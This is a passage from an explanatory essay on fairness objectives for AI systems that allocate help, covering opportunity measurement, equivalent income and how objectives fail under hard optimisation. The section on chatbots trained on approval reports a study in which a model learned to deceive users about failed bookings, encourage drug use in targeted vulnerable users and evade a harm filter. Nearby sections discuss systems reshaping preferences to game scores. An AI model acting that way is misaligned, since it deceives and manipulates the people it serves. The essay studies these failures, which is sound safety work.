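Brunori and colleagues used regression trees to define the types instead of choosing them by hand. The algorithm tests whether each circumstance is related to income, selects the one with the strongest evidence of a relation, and splits the sample in two where the difference in income is clearest. It repeats this within each group until no relation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The final groups are the types. The stopping rule limits overfitting, and the splits can capture interactions, such as a father's occupation mattering only for people born abroad.

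A single tree can change a lot when the sample changes slightly. Brunori and colleagues therefore also used a forest, which averages the predictions of 200 trees. They fitted each tree to a random 60% or so of the sample and chose each split from a random selection of circumstances.

Brunori and colleagues used data from a 2011 survey of 31 European countries. The outcome was disposable household income, adjusted for household size, among people aged 30 to 60. The circumstances included sex, country of birth, parents' education and occupation, and whether the family owned its home when the person was 14. They fitted each method to two-thirds of each country's sample and tested it on the rest. On average, a standard regression's squared prediction error was 7.8% larger than the forest's, and a single tree's was 2.2% larger. The regression gave higher estimates of unequal opportunity than the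 forest in 21 countries, and made Sweden and the Netherlands look similar to Germany and France.

Nobody knows the true extent of unequal opportunity, so better predictions do not prove that the forests' estimates of it are right. Comparing them with separate estimates of how closely children's incomes follow their parents' in ten countries is more reassuring. The forests' ranking of these countries had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from those estimates, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for three earlier studies of the same survey.

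The forests still seem to underestimate unequal opportunity, even for the circumstances they include. Escanciano and Terschuur (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning U-Statistics*, explain that machine-learning methods make predictions more accurate overall by introducing some bias, which pulls the predictions towards the average. In the example of the four workers, a model with this bias might predict 22 and 28 instead of 20 and 30, which would reduce the share explained by parents' schooling from 40% to 24%.

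Their correction uses the predictions only to decide which member of each pair is expected to earn more, and then takes the difference between the pair's actual incomes. In the four pairs with one worker from each type, the worker with graduate parents earns 10 more, 10 less, 30 more and 10 more than the other. These differences add up to 40, so the corrected share is 40% again. To avoid overfitting, Escanciano and Terschuur predict each pair's incomes with a model fitted to other people.

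The June 2026 version of their paper applies this method to a 2019 survey of 29 European countries. The table shows the share of income inequality that circumstances explain in five of those countries.

| Country | Forest alone | Corrected estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5% | 7% | 1–13% |
| Germany | 16% | 21% | 17–26% |
| Spain | 38% | 42% | 40–45% |
| Romania | 47% | 56% | 53–59% |
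| Bulgaria | 49% | 60% | 57–63% |

The choice of algorithm also matters less after the correction. Uncorrected estimates for the same country sometimes differed by nearly 40 percentage points across six algorithms, but the corrected ones were close together.

One year's income can also mislead, because a trainee surgeon may earn less than a plumber of the same age. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how income changes with age in each type, using 2023 survey data on 27,301 people in Spain. Using all 15 circumstances in the survey left the estimates essentially unchanged. The method assumes that today's young people will follow the same income path as older people of their type, which may not hold if the economy changes.

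### An objective for allocating preschool places

A planner can build this measure into an objective. *Locally Robust Policy Learning* (Terschuur, 2025) multiplies the average outcome by one minus the Gini coefficient of the predictions. For the four workers, the average is 25 and the Gini coefficient of the predictions from parents' schooling is 0.1, so the objective is 25 × 0.9 = 22.5. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) proposes a family of objectives in which one parameter sets how strongly the planner dislikes unequal opportunity. A higher value gives disadvantaged types more weight. Data on incomes and circumstances cannot determine how large the parameter should be.

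Terschuur applied his objective to preschool places in the United States, using data on 2,971 people. The outcome was average earnings between the ages of 25 and 35. Listing circumstances is fairly easy here, because small children are not responsible for whatever leads them to attend preschool. The circumstances explained about 44% of the inequality in earnings. Terschuur estimated that preschool raised later earnings by $4,622 a year on average, but lowered them for some children of highly educated mothers.

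He then searched for the best simple rule for allocating places by parents' income and mother's education. The rule that maximised his opportunity objective gave places to 84% of children and reduced the share of inequality explained by circumstances to an estimated 35%. The same rule also maximised average earnings, so the concern for opportunity did not change the allocation here. Terschuur attributes this to the pattern of effects in these data and does not expect it to hold generally. He also notes that allocating places by family background might not be enforceable or ethical.

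### Paths not taken

Measuring how well circumstances predict earnings does not require causal knowledge, but choosing a preschool policy requires knowing how preschool affects earnings. Each child either attended or did not, so the records never show what that child would have earned otherwise. To estimate this, Terschuur assumes that among children with the same recorded background, attendance is unrelated to anything else that affects earnings. He also assumes that every kind of background includes some children who attended and some who did not.

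The first assumption can easily fail. Suppose preschool has no effect on later earnings, and half the families with a given background are especially ambitious for their children. Children from the ambitious families later earn 40 and the others earn 30. If 80% of the ambitious families and 20% of the others use preschool, children who attended will earn 38 on average and those who did not will earn 32. A system that relied on these records would hand out preschool places and report more equal opportunities, although nobody's prospects had improved.

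The second assumption fails when everyone of a certain type has been excluded from an option. If nobody with Dev's background has ever gone to university, there is no data on how such a person would do there. A system could only extrapolate from people with more advantages, but the excluded people are the ones an egalitarian most wants to know about.

Allocating places at random would solve the problem of ambitious families, but even a perfect experiment may not reveal how opportunities are distributed. In two hypothetical towns, people can learn a trade or go to university. In the first, half the people would earn 40 on either path, and the other half would earn 10 on either. In the second, everyone would earn 40 on one path and 10 on the other, with half suited to each. If paths were assigned at random, half the people on each path would earn 40 and half would earn 10 in both towns, even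 though everyone in the second town has an option worth 40 and only half the people in the first do.

These data therefore do not identify opportunity, however many people take part. More detailed information could help if it predicted who was suited to which path. Letting people choose could also help, since everyone in the second town would earn 40 if they knew what suited them. But if they chose badly, the system could not determine from their earnings whether they lacked good options or had failed to find them, and Arneson's theory treats these two cases differently.

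The test that machine-learning researchers call "equality of opportunity" avoids these difficulties because it requires much less. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) defines it as the requirement that people whose true outcome is favourable be equally likely to be classified that way, whatever their group.

### When prediction improves

These measures count whatever a model can predict from circumstances as luck. Better prediction can therefore shrink the part of a person's outcome that the system attributes to choice. *Educational Inequality of Opportunity and Mobility in Europe* (2022) states that if circumstances predict outcomes perfectly, inequality of opportunity equals inequality of outcome.

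Parents' schooling explained 40% of the inequality among the four workers, and schooling and region together explained 60%. If further circumstances predicted everyone's earnings exactly, the predictions would be 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the share explained would be 100%. Terschuur's objective would fall from 22.5 to 25 × (1 − 0.25) = 18.75. A planner who objected to inequality in earnings whatever its source would calculate the same number.

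Roemer's rule changes in the same way. Suppose the data described circumstances in enough detail to put each of the six people in the table of policies into a separate type. No differences in effort would remain within a type, so the worst outcome at every rank would be that of the worst-off person. Roemer's rule would then be maximin applied to individuals. Policies A, B and C would score 10, 18 and 20, and the planner would switch from B to C, although nothing about the six people had changed.

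Similarly, if a model could predict from Cleo's upbringing that she would cultivate an expensive taste, the system would class the taste as a circumstance and compensate her for it in full, as it would under equal welfare.

Current surveys are far from this limit. Even in Bulgaria, circumstances explain only 60% of income inequality. The other 40% includes unrecorded circumstances, luck in adult life and errors in the data, as well as choice. A system with access to people's childhood medical and school records might attribute some of this remainder to circumstances, and would often be right. If an undiagnosed illness held someone back, the earlier estimate wrongly attributed the result to low effort.

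Designers can at least avoid treating choices as circumstances by excluding records such as Cleo's purchases, which might predict her taste almost perfectly but result from it. Excluding them does not help if her upbringing alone is enough to predict the taste.

### Whether a predictable choice is still a choice

Compatibilists, who think responsibility is compatible with determinism, deny that people aren't responsible for a choice just because it was predictable. If you leave your wallet with an honest friend, you can be almost certain of getting it back, but your friend still deserves credit for returning it. On a common version of this view, people are responsible for a choice if they had acceptable alternatives, understood them, and would have chosen differently given a good enough reason, and a more accurate prediction doesn't change whether they meet these conditions.

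The reply is sound, and shows that accurate prediction alone does not turn a choice into luck. It also means that a model of outcomes measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model gives two school-leavers, Kit and Lee, the same 95% chance of not going to university. Kit has a place and a grant but would rather play in a band. Lee wants to go but has no money. A compatibilist would hold only Kit responsible for not going.

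To tell them apart, a system would have to model how each choice comes about, including which options the person had and understood, and how the choice would change if the reasons for it changed. Suppose a government offered grants at random to school-leavers like Lee, and the proportion going to university rose from 5% to 60%. This would be good evidence that lack of money had been stopping many of them. If the proportion barely rose, the result would be harder to interpret, because the school-leavers might prefer other work, face some other barrier or, like Dev, have learned not to want what they could not have.

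The system would also have to separate the ways a circumstance affects outcomes. Suppose people of type 1 earn 10 less on average than people of type 2, 6 because they have fewer training places and 4 because they more often choose lower-paid work that they prefer. A compatibilist might compensate them only for the 6. The usual measures count all 10 as unequal opportunity, and data on background and earnings do not show how to divide the gap.

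Roemer would defend counting all 10, because nobody chooses the upbringing that forms their preferences. Scanlon's example of religion counts against this, since believers do not usually regard the convictions they grew up with as bad luck. So even a complete causal model of how upbringing led to a choice would not settle whether the resulting preference should count as the person's own.

Brunori and colleagues note that Roemer left the list of circumstances to a political process. If the public sets the list, a better algorithm can estimate the effects of the listed circumstances more accurately but cannot add new ones. People can then openly dispute the line between choice and luck, and it will not move whenever the developers acquire more data. But until the public changes the list, anyone whose bad luck is missing from it has to bear that luck as though it were their own doing.

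## What each objective rewards when a system optimises it hard

In most of the examples so far, a faulty measure led the system to give someone the wrong number of hours. But a system that maximises a score can also change the things the score depends on, such as what people want, which goods appear in the records and which setbacks count as bad luck. Optimising a measure may therefore make it inaccurate, even if it was accurate when designers tested it.

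In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when an objective leaves something out. A person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine can trade away whatever remains of it for more of the attributes the objective includes.

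Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
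| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, so designers who tested the system halfway through would conclude that the objective works. By the end, the true value is lower than at the start. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, the loss is limited only by how far the attributes missing from the objective can fall.

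*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including every attribute does not solve the problem if the objective weighs them wrongly. Maximising an objective that rises with every attribute will at least lead to an outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But for any such outcome, however little people value it, some objective of this kind ranks it first. A restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

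They also show how much damage one wrong score can do. Two trains approach a junction where a machine controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. The machine scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1. Suppose it picks each setting with probability proportional to e^(k × score), where k measures how hard it optimises. The trains crash 25% of the time if k is 0, 31% if k is 1, 70% if k is 10 and over 99% if k is 50. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and one wrong score could still be enough to cause a crash.

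Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but they do not prove that training is likely to produce them. They suggest limiting how hard a system optimises, for example with a quantiliser, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. At the junction with ten switches, a quantiliser that picks from the top half would choose the wrongly scored setting only once in 512 times, and the best setting just as rarely.

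### Welfare: making people easier to please

Equalising welfare gave each of the four people 280 units of welfare from the 1,260 hours. If the system made Cleo's taste ordinary, everyone's welfare would rise to 360. If it made everyone as easily contented as Dev, whose preferences have adapted to deprivation, welfare would rise to 630. Reaching 630 without changing anybody would take 2,835 hours, more than twice as many as the system has.

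Everyone would get 315 hours. Total welfare would rise from 1,120 to 2,520, but the increase would not enable people to do more, since total functioning would fall slightly, from 1,120 to 1,102.5.

Under an egalitarian rule, the system gains most by changing whoever is hardest to please. Raising Cleo's rate from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts everyone's welfare from 280 to 302, while raising Dev's rate from 2 to 2.1 lifts it only to 281.5. A system that maximised total welfare would give Dev every hour, so a small change would increase the total only if it made Dev even easier to please.

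Teachers and therapists also change what people want, often for the better, but the score rises by the same amount whether or not Cleo would welcome the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a model in which a system's actions can change how a person evaluates them. An obvious objective scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. In one example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once they have changed his preferences he rates it at +100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead changes his preferences, while one that plans only one step ahead does not. Planning over shorter periods is not a general solution, though. Clickbait pleases people now but reduces their trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses it and a far-sighted one avoids it.

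Designers could instead score everything by people's initial preferences. The system would then keep using Cleo's original rate of one half and would gain nothing directly by changing her rate. But it would also ignore changes people make for themselves. If Dev learned to want more and his rate fell from 2 to 1, the system would still give him 140 hours and record 280 units of welfare, although he would now get only 140 units.

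Optimising for a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimised for his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him at it however unhappy he was.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones based on a person's final preferences and on the preferences the person would have developed without the system. They find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if the person would rank it at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. This would stop the system from dulling Cleo's taste against her present wishes, but also from encouraging Dev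 to expect more if his contented self objected. In Bob's case, the only plan it allows is doing nothing.

These examples are small and invented, and the analysis assumes that the system has full information about which preferences are possible and how its actions affect them. Real systems have much less information, so choosing an objective would be at least as hard for them.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant with a broad remit, partly because preferences change. They think it should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. Such a standard could forbid an assistant from making people easier to satisfy. That constraint seems sensible, but it does not determine how many hours Cleo should get.

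### Chatbots trained on approval

Training on users' ratings can produce this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model with safety training. Other language models played the users, who gave the chatbot a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on the clearest successes and failures, and they repeated this until its ratings stopped improving. They used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

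- Users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or theft.
- Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool failed without their seeing the error.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. The case of the undecided users is closest to changing what people want. In a set-up that Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and could then rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

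They then changed the first situation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were about the same as before training.

This result is especially worrying if the system is egalitarian. The 2% gave the chatbot high ratings, so a system that applied maximin to ratings would count them among the best-off and help others instead.

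Two safeguards worked only partly. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some situations, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training over longer ones was too unstable. No real people took part. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can reward manipulation, but it does not show how often deployed chatbots manipulate people.

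### Resources: moving value out of the accounts

A system that equalises resources can't improve its score by changing people's tastes, but it can by changing the form their resources take. Suppose it sets pay for a manager who earns $100,000 and a cleaner who earns $40,000, and is scored on the gap between their salaries. It can close that gap by replacing $60,000 of the manager's salary with a free flat of the same value, which doesn't help the cleaner.

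Maximin would not reward this, because the cleaner's salary stays the same. But it would reward replacing sick pay and flexible hours worth $10,000 to her with an extra $5,000 in salary. Her recorded pay would rise to $45,000, but she would be $5,000 worse off. The system would be trading something missing from the objective for something included in it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

The natural safeguard is to broaden the accounts to include flats, sick pay and flexible hours. Designers then have to put a value on things that have no market price and collect more information about people's lives. The accounts will still leave something out, such as how pleasant the work is, which the system can then sacrifice to score higher.

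Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that its objective leaves out, which is hard to do without a complete list of attributes. The other is to keep updating the objective so that it includes whatever matters most at the time. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement matter most at the start, because they are scarce and easy to increase. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop optimising or change the objective.

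Updating the objective works only if the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If it can waste resources, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately. The designers also have to monitor the attributes missing from the objective, such as the cleaner's working conditions, even if they cannot put a value on them.

### Capability: trivial options and useful lies

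Because individual power gives every attainable goal the same weight, a system can raise the score by adding options that hardly differ. Suppose a van can take Ben to any of four places, which gives him 2 bits of power. The system could add twelve more places or let him choose among four van colours. If each combination of place and colour is a separate goal, either change gives him 16 goals and 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham's allowance for human error limits how many options the system offers at once, but it does not favour places over colours.

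Designers could give options less weight when they are similar. One simple method replaces the number of options, n, with an effective number:

n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

zᵢⱼ is the similarity of options i and j, from 0 for options with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If trips to the same place in vans of different colours have a similarity of 0.9, Ben's 16 options count as 4.3, and the colours add only 0.1 bits.

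The drawback is that somebody has to judge how similar two options are, and an outsider may judge this badly. Suppose a designer who is not religious gives two places of worship a similarity of 0.9. Together they count as 1.05 options, so if one closed, the score for a member of its congregation who could attend either would fall by only 0.07 bits instead of 1.

The measure also rewards false beliefs that help people coordinate. In one example, a park stays usable only if visitors wrongly think everyone else picks up litter. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's aggregate power. But this defence assumes the measure captures everything that matters, which is the point in dispute.

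Heitzig and Potham's proposed penalty on such lies would mean giving up the park. Because the penalty compares people's beliefs with the system's model, it could also encourage the system to spread its own mistakes. If the model underestimated how willing Dev's neighbours were to help him, the system could reduce the penalty by persuading Dev that they would refuse.

Heitzig and Potham's rule for choosing actions has the same form as the one at the railway junction, so it gives less protection the harder the system optimises.

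### Opportunity: describing bad luck as choice

An objective based on opportunity penalises only the inequality that the system attributes to circumstances, so the system can raise its score by attributing less inequality to them. Terschuur's objective, for example, starts from average earnings and deducts more when the earnings predicted from circumstances are more unequal. The four workers in the table earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 in every row.

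| Circumstances the system uses | Predicted earnings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' schooling and region | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 21.25 |
| Parents' schooling | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 22.5 |
| Parents' schooling, with a less accurate model | 22, 28, 22, 28 | 23.5 |
| None | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 |

The system does best when it has no information about anyone's background. It could also gain by treating people's circumstances as their own fault. Equal functioning gave Ben 504 hours and brought everyone to 252 units. If the system classified Ben's impairment as the result of his own carelessness, it would count him as able to reach what Ana can reach with the same hours. It would then give everyone 315 hours, which is 189 fewer than Ben had under equal functioning, and report equal opportunities at 315 units.

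The system can also offer options that people cannot really use. It might offer Lee, the school-leaver who wants to go to university but has no money, a grant with an application form he cannot understand. If he doesn't apply, the records will show that he turned down an opportunity.

A system that only allocates preschool places cannot do most of this. The danger arises when it also maintains the data, fits the model or decides who was at fault. Designers can reduce the danger by fixing the list of circumstances and having somebody else estimate their effects, though this disadvantages anyone whose bad luck is not on the list.

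Even with a fixed list, the system can take shortcuts. Suppose the list includes only parents' schooling, so the system compares the average earnings of the workers on 10 and 30 with those of the workers on 20 and 40. Helping the worker on 30 to earn 50 would make the two averages equal, and so would helping the worker on 10 to earn 30. If the first option is cheaper because that worker's region has more jobs, the system will choose it and leave the other worker on 10.

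### Whether anyone would object

The cleaner knows she has lost her sick pay, and Ben knows that carelessness did not cause his impairment. Both can complain, and a designer who listens can correct the accounts or the classification. Ben can also point out that he has no use for a choice of colours. But once a system has changed Cleo's taste, she may sincerely say she is better off, and the visitors to the park have no reason to doubt what they believe about one another.

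This is a reason to prefer resources or opportunity as the objective for a system that optimises hard, provided people can appeal. It applies even if welfare is what ultimately matters, because optimising a welfare score can stop people from reporting that something is wrong.

A designer who still chooses welfare as the objective needs evidence that doesn't depend on how satisfied people say they are. A separate record of functioning, for example, would show no improvement if the system made everyone as easily contented as Dev. Training the system on that record as well would be risky, because it might learn to get round the record, as the chatbot in the booking task got round the filter.

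## Combining several currencies in one objective

A designer who finds no single currency convincing might use several. The most cautious way is to act only where they all agree, moving help from one person to another only if the first has more of every currency. This requires no weights, so the designer doesn't have to index primary goods or decide how to combine the parts of Cohen's advantage. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, traces the idea to Sen, who suggested calling one person better off than another when everyone's preferences about capabilities agree on it. Rawls also considered using this kind of agreement to identify the worst-off group.

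### When every currency agrees

If Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev each have 315 hours of help, nobody is worst off in every currency, because Ben has the lowest functioning and Cleo the lowest welfare. Comparing people in pairs helps a little. Dev has more welfare than Ben (630 against 315) and more functioning (315 against 157.5), so the system may move hours from Dev to Ben. After it moves 105 hours, both have 420 units of welfare and 210 of functioning, and the rule allows no further transfers.

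Even that transfer is doubtful. It would be ruled out if the system corrected Dev's preferences for his deprivation, because his welfare would then equal Ben's. It would also be ruled out if the designer counted hours as a third currency, because both men start with 315 hours.

Each added currency makes the rule less decisive. If a division equalises any one currency, nobody has more of every currency than anyone else. A rule that counts welfare, functioning and hours therefore allows a division that equalises any of the three, although Ben gets 280 hours under equal welfare and 504 under equal functioning.

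Real data show the same pattern. *Does the choice of well-being measure matter empirically?* (Decancq and Neumann, 2016) ranked people in a German survey by income, an index of objective conditions, life satisfaction and two measures based on their preferences. If the five measures had agreed perfectly, 10% of people would have been in the bottom tenth on all of them, but fewer than 1% were.

### Transfers that conflict with what everyone prefers

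A rule that rarely applies might still be safe to follow when it does. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that it is not. They consider two principles for ranking distributions of several goods:

- Transfer: if one person has more of every good than another, moving some goods from the first to the second, without reversing their positions, does not make the distribution worse.
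- Unanimity (the weak Pareto principle): if everyone prefers one distribution to another, it is better.

As soon as two people have different preferences, no consistent ranking satisfies both principles, even if it is allowed to leave some distributions uncompared.

Suppose Nora and Omar receive home care and transport. Nora values an hour of home care twice as much as an hour of transport, and Omar does the reverse. The system can hire mostly carers, which gives 20 hours of care and 8 of transport, or mostly drivers, which gives 8 hours of care and 20 of transport.

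| Plan | Nora's care and transport | Omar's care and transport | Nora's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 11 and 7 | 19 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 and 11 | 1 and 9 | 25 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 and 10 | 4 and 10 | 18 | 24 |

Under plan 1, Omar has more of both goods than Nora, so the transfer principle allows the move to plan 2. Both people prefer plan 3 to plan 2. Under plan 3, Nora has more of both goods, so the transfer principle allows the move to plan 4. But both prefer plan 1 to plan 4. A system that followed both principles could cycle through the four plans forever, counting every step as no worse than the last and half of them as improvements. The example involves no comparison of Nora's scores with Omar's, and the cycle remains if each transfer leaves the giver slightly ahead.

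With two people, the conflict can arise only if the totals change, as they do here when the system hires different staff. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that with three or more people it can arise even when the totals are fixed.

Putting one principle first and using the other only for pairs the first does not rank leads to the same circle as before. Nora and Omar disagree about plans 1 and 2, and about plans 3 and 4, so unanimity ranks neither pair and the transfer principle ranks both.

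One of the principles therefore has to be given up, at least partly. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think a planner can still compare bundles directly where preferences are unknown or where it would be wrong to use them. Their example of preferences it would be wrong to use comes from the black market in kidneys, which reveals what poor people would accept for a kidney and what rich people would pay. Few of us would want a planner to use those preferences to decide what distribution is fair.

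In other cases, Fleurbaey would keep respecting preferences and limit the comparison of bundles. A variation on the example supports him. Suppose Nora has 2 hours of care and 12 of transport, and Omar has 1 and 9. Nora seems better off because she has more of both. But Nora would be just as happy with 7 and 2, and Omar with 9 and 5. If the system makes both changes, Omar has more of both and seems better off, although neither thinks their own situation has improved or worsened.

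### Equivalent income

Fleurbaey proposes a measure that combines income with other things people care about, using each person's own preferences as the weights. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with a fixed set of reference conditions such as good health, they would find exactly as good as their actual situation. If person i has income mᵢ and conditions zᵢ, and the reference conditions are z₀, the equivalent income Mᵢ is the solution to

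uᵢ(Mᵢ, z₀) = uᵢ(mᵢ, zᵢ)

It equals actual income minus what the person would pay to move from their actual conditions to the reference ones.

Suppose Vera earns $30,000 a year and Hugo $22,000, and both have the same chronic pain. Vera would give up $12,000 a year to be free of it, and Hugo would give up $2,000. Iris is healthy and earns $19,000. She minds pain about as much as Hugo does, and would need to earn $21,000 to be as well off with it as she is now.

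| Person | Actual income | Health | Equivalent income, reference of good health | Equivalent income, reference of chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | $30,000 | Chronic pain | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Hugo | $22,000 | Chronic pain | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Iris | $19,000 | Good | $19,000 | $21,000 |

With good health as the reference, Vera is the worst off of the three, although she has the highest income and is no less healthy than Hugo. Respecting her judgement about how bad the pain is means accepting this result.

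Willingness to pay is a poor measure for a system to equalise directly, because poor people can offer little. To calculate equivalent income, the system instead subtracts willingness to pay from the person's own income. If Dev would pay little for better health because he is poor, his equivalent income is still low, since his actual income is low.

The same method works with hours of help in place of income and no impairment as the reference. If Ben would accept half as many hours to be free of his impairment, equalising equivalent hours gives him 504 and the others 252 each, as equal functioning did. If he would give up only a fifth of his hours, he gets about 371 and the others about 296 each. Ben's cheerfulness, Dev's contentment and Cleo's expensive taste make no difference. But if Ben has grown so used to his impairment that he would give up nothing to lose it, he gets 315 hours. Adaptive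 preferences are therefore still a problem, though a smaller one than under equal welfare.

### What a system would have to estimate

To use the measure, a system must know how each person trades income against every other condition on the list. Fleurbaey describes three sources of data and finds problems with each. People's choices reveal trade-offs only where they have options, and some of those choices are mistakes. People answering surveys about trade-offs have little time or reason to think. Satisfaction scores reflect mood and adaptation. He hopes combining the three will work better.

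Some people may not have the preferences that the formula requires. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with lives of perfect health and social relations at various incomes. They let people answer "Don't know", and 26% did. For these people, the method gives a range of equivalent incomes instead of a single figure.

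Burone and Decancq show that, under four axioms, the only way to turn the range into one number is

(1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end

where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one person's range runs from $12,000 to $28,000 and another's equivalent income is exactly $16,000. The first person is worse off if α is below 1/4, and the second if it is above. In the Dutch data, only 42% of the people in the bottom tenth at α = 0 were still there at α = 1. Setting α at 0 looks like the cautious choice, but two-thirds of the people it picked out as worst off had answered "Don't know", and they tended to have higher incomes. A system that used it would give priority to indecision as well as to hardship.

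### Whether the reference is arbitrary

Economists have objected to equivalent income mainly because its ranking of people depends on the reference. In the table, changing the reference from good health to chronic pain moves Vera from worst off to best off and makes Iris the worst off, although nothing about their lives or preferences has changed.

Fleurbaey replies that some references are easier to defend than others. The measure compares two people who both live under the reference conditions by income alone, so a good reference is one where ignoring their other differences seems right. Good health is suitable because nobody thinks a healthy person has a claim to more money just for valuing their health less than another healthy person does. Chronic pain is unsuitable, since a comparison of two people in pain should consider how much each of them minds it.

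Using the normal level as the reference works well for health, but less well for public services or friendship, where Fleurbaey finds it hard to say what the normal level is. For work, choosing a reference can amount to choosing a theory of justice. In his slides *Well-being measurement and fairness*, Fleurbaey considers comparing workers by what they could have at their own wage if they worked some reference number of hours. If the reference is no work, a surgeon and a cleaner who both have no savings count as equally well off, and the result is the libertarian view that people may keep what they earn. If the reference is full-time work, the surgeon counts as rich even if she works one day a week, and the result is the "slavery of the talented" that Dworkin wanted to avoid.

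A planner must also choose a unit. It could measure how well off a person is by the income that would be as good for them as their actual life, or by the length of life that would be as good at a reference income. *Equivalent income versus equivalent lifetime* (Onder, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2022) finds that the two indexes have different properties when used to compare people.

The distribution rule also matters, because maximising the sum of equivalent incomes can favour transfers from poorer people to richer ones. In an example of Fleurbaey's, two people in fair health have incomes of 100 and 200 and equivalent incomes of 80 and 150. A transfer from the poorer to the richer changes their incomes to 90 and 210 and their equivalent incomes to 75 and 190. The richer person's equivalent income rises by so much because they now mind being in only fair health much less. A planner who maximised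 the sum would approve the transfer, since the total rises from 230 to 265, but one who followed maximin would reject it because the poorer person ends up worse off. Fleurbaey reports that only absolute priority for the worse-off rules out such transfers in general, and he is inclined to count this in favour of absolute priority. Designers who share Sen's worry about tiny gains outweighing huge losses will find that rule less attractive.

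### Different currencies for different domains

A designer may not need to combine the currencies if each applies to a different area of life. The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a similar view in *Spheres of Justice*, and the economist James Tobin argued in 1970 that some goods, such as health care and housing, should not depend on income. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, applies Walzer's idea to automated decisions. A test that everyone has an equal chance to take may be a fair way to fill a job, but it would be an unfair way to decide who can vote. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may suit the selection of job candidates, while airport security may call for searching groups at equal rates even if they pose different risks.

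The view that some goods belong to separate domains explains why we sometimes refuse to let people trade. Two citizens might both gain if one sold the other a vote, and a planner who relied on unanimity would have to allow it. Someone who thinks votes belong to a separate domain can forbid the sale while accepting that both would prefer it.

For a system that divides one budget, though, the hard choice is where to draw the border between domains. Suppose it divides help with washing, dressing and getting about to equalise functioning, and divides all other help equally. If 500 of the 1,260 hours count as help with basic tasks, Ben gets 390 hours and the others get 290 each. If 1,000 do, he gets 465 and the others get 265 each. Neither currency determines where the border should be.

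Choosing a domain may not settle what to equalise within it. Manski cites work by Jeff Dominitz on police searches of cars for drugs. If police search one driver in ten in each of two groups, but drivers in the second group are twice as likely to carry drugs, equal search rates lead to unequal rates of finding drugs.

A person can also be slightly worse off than everyone else in every domain. The inequality in each domain might be small, so seeing the disadvantage across the person's whole life requires a measure that spans the domains.

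### Weights that express moral uncertainty

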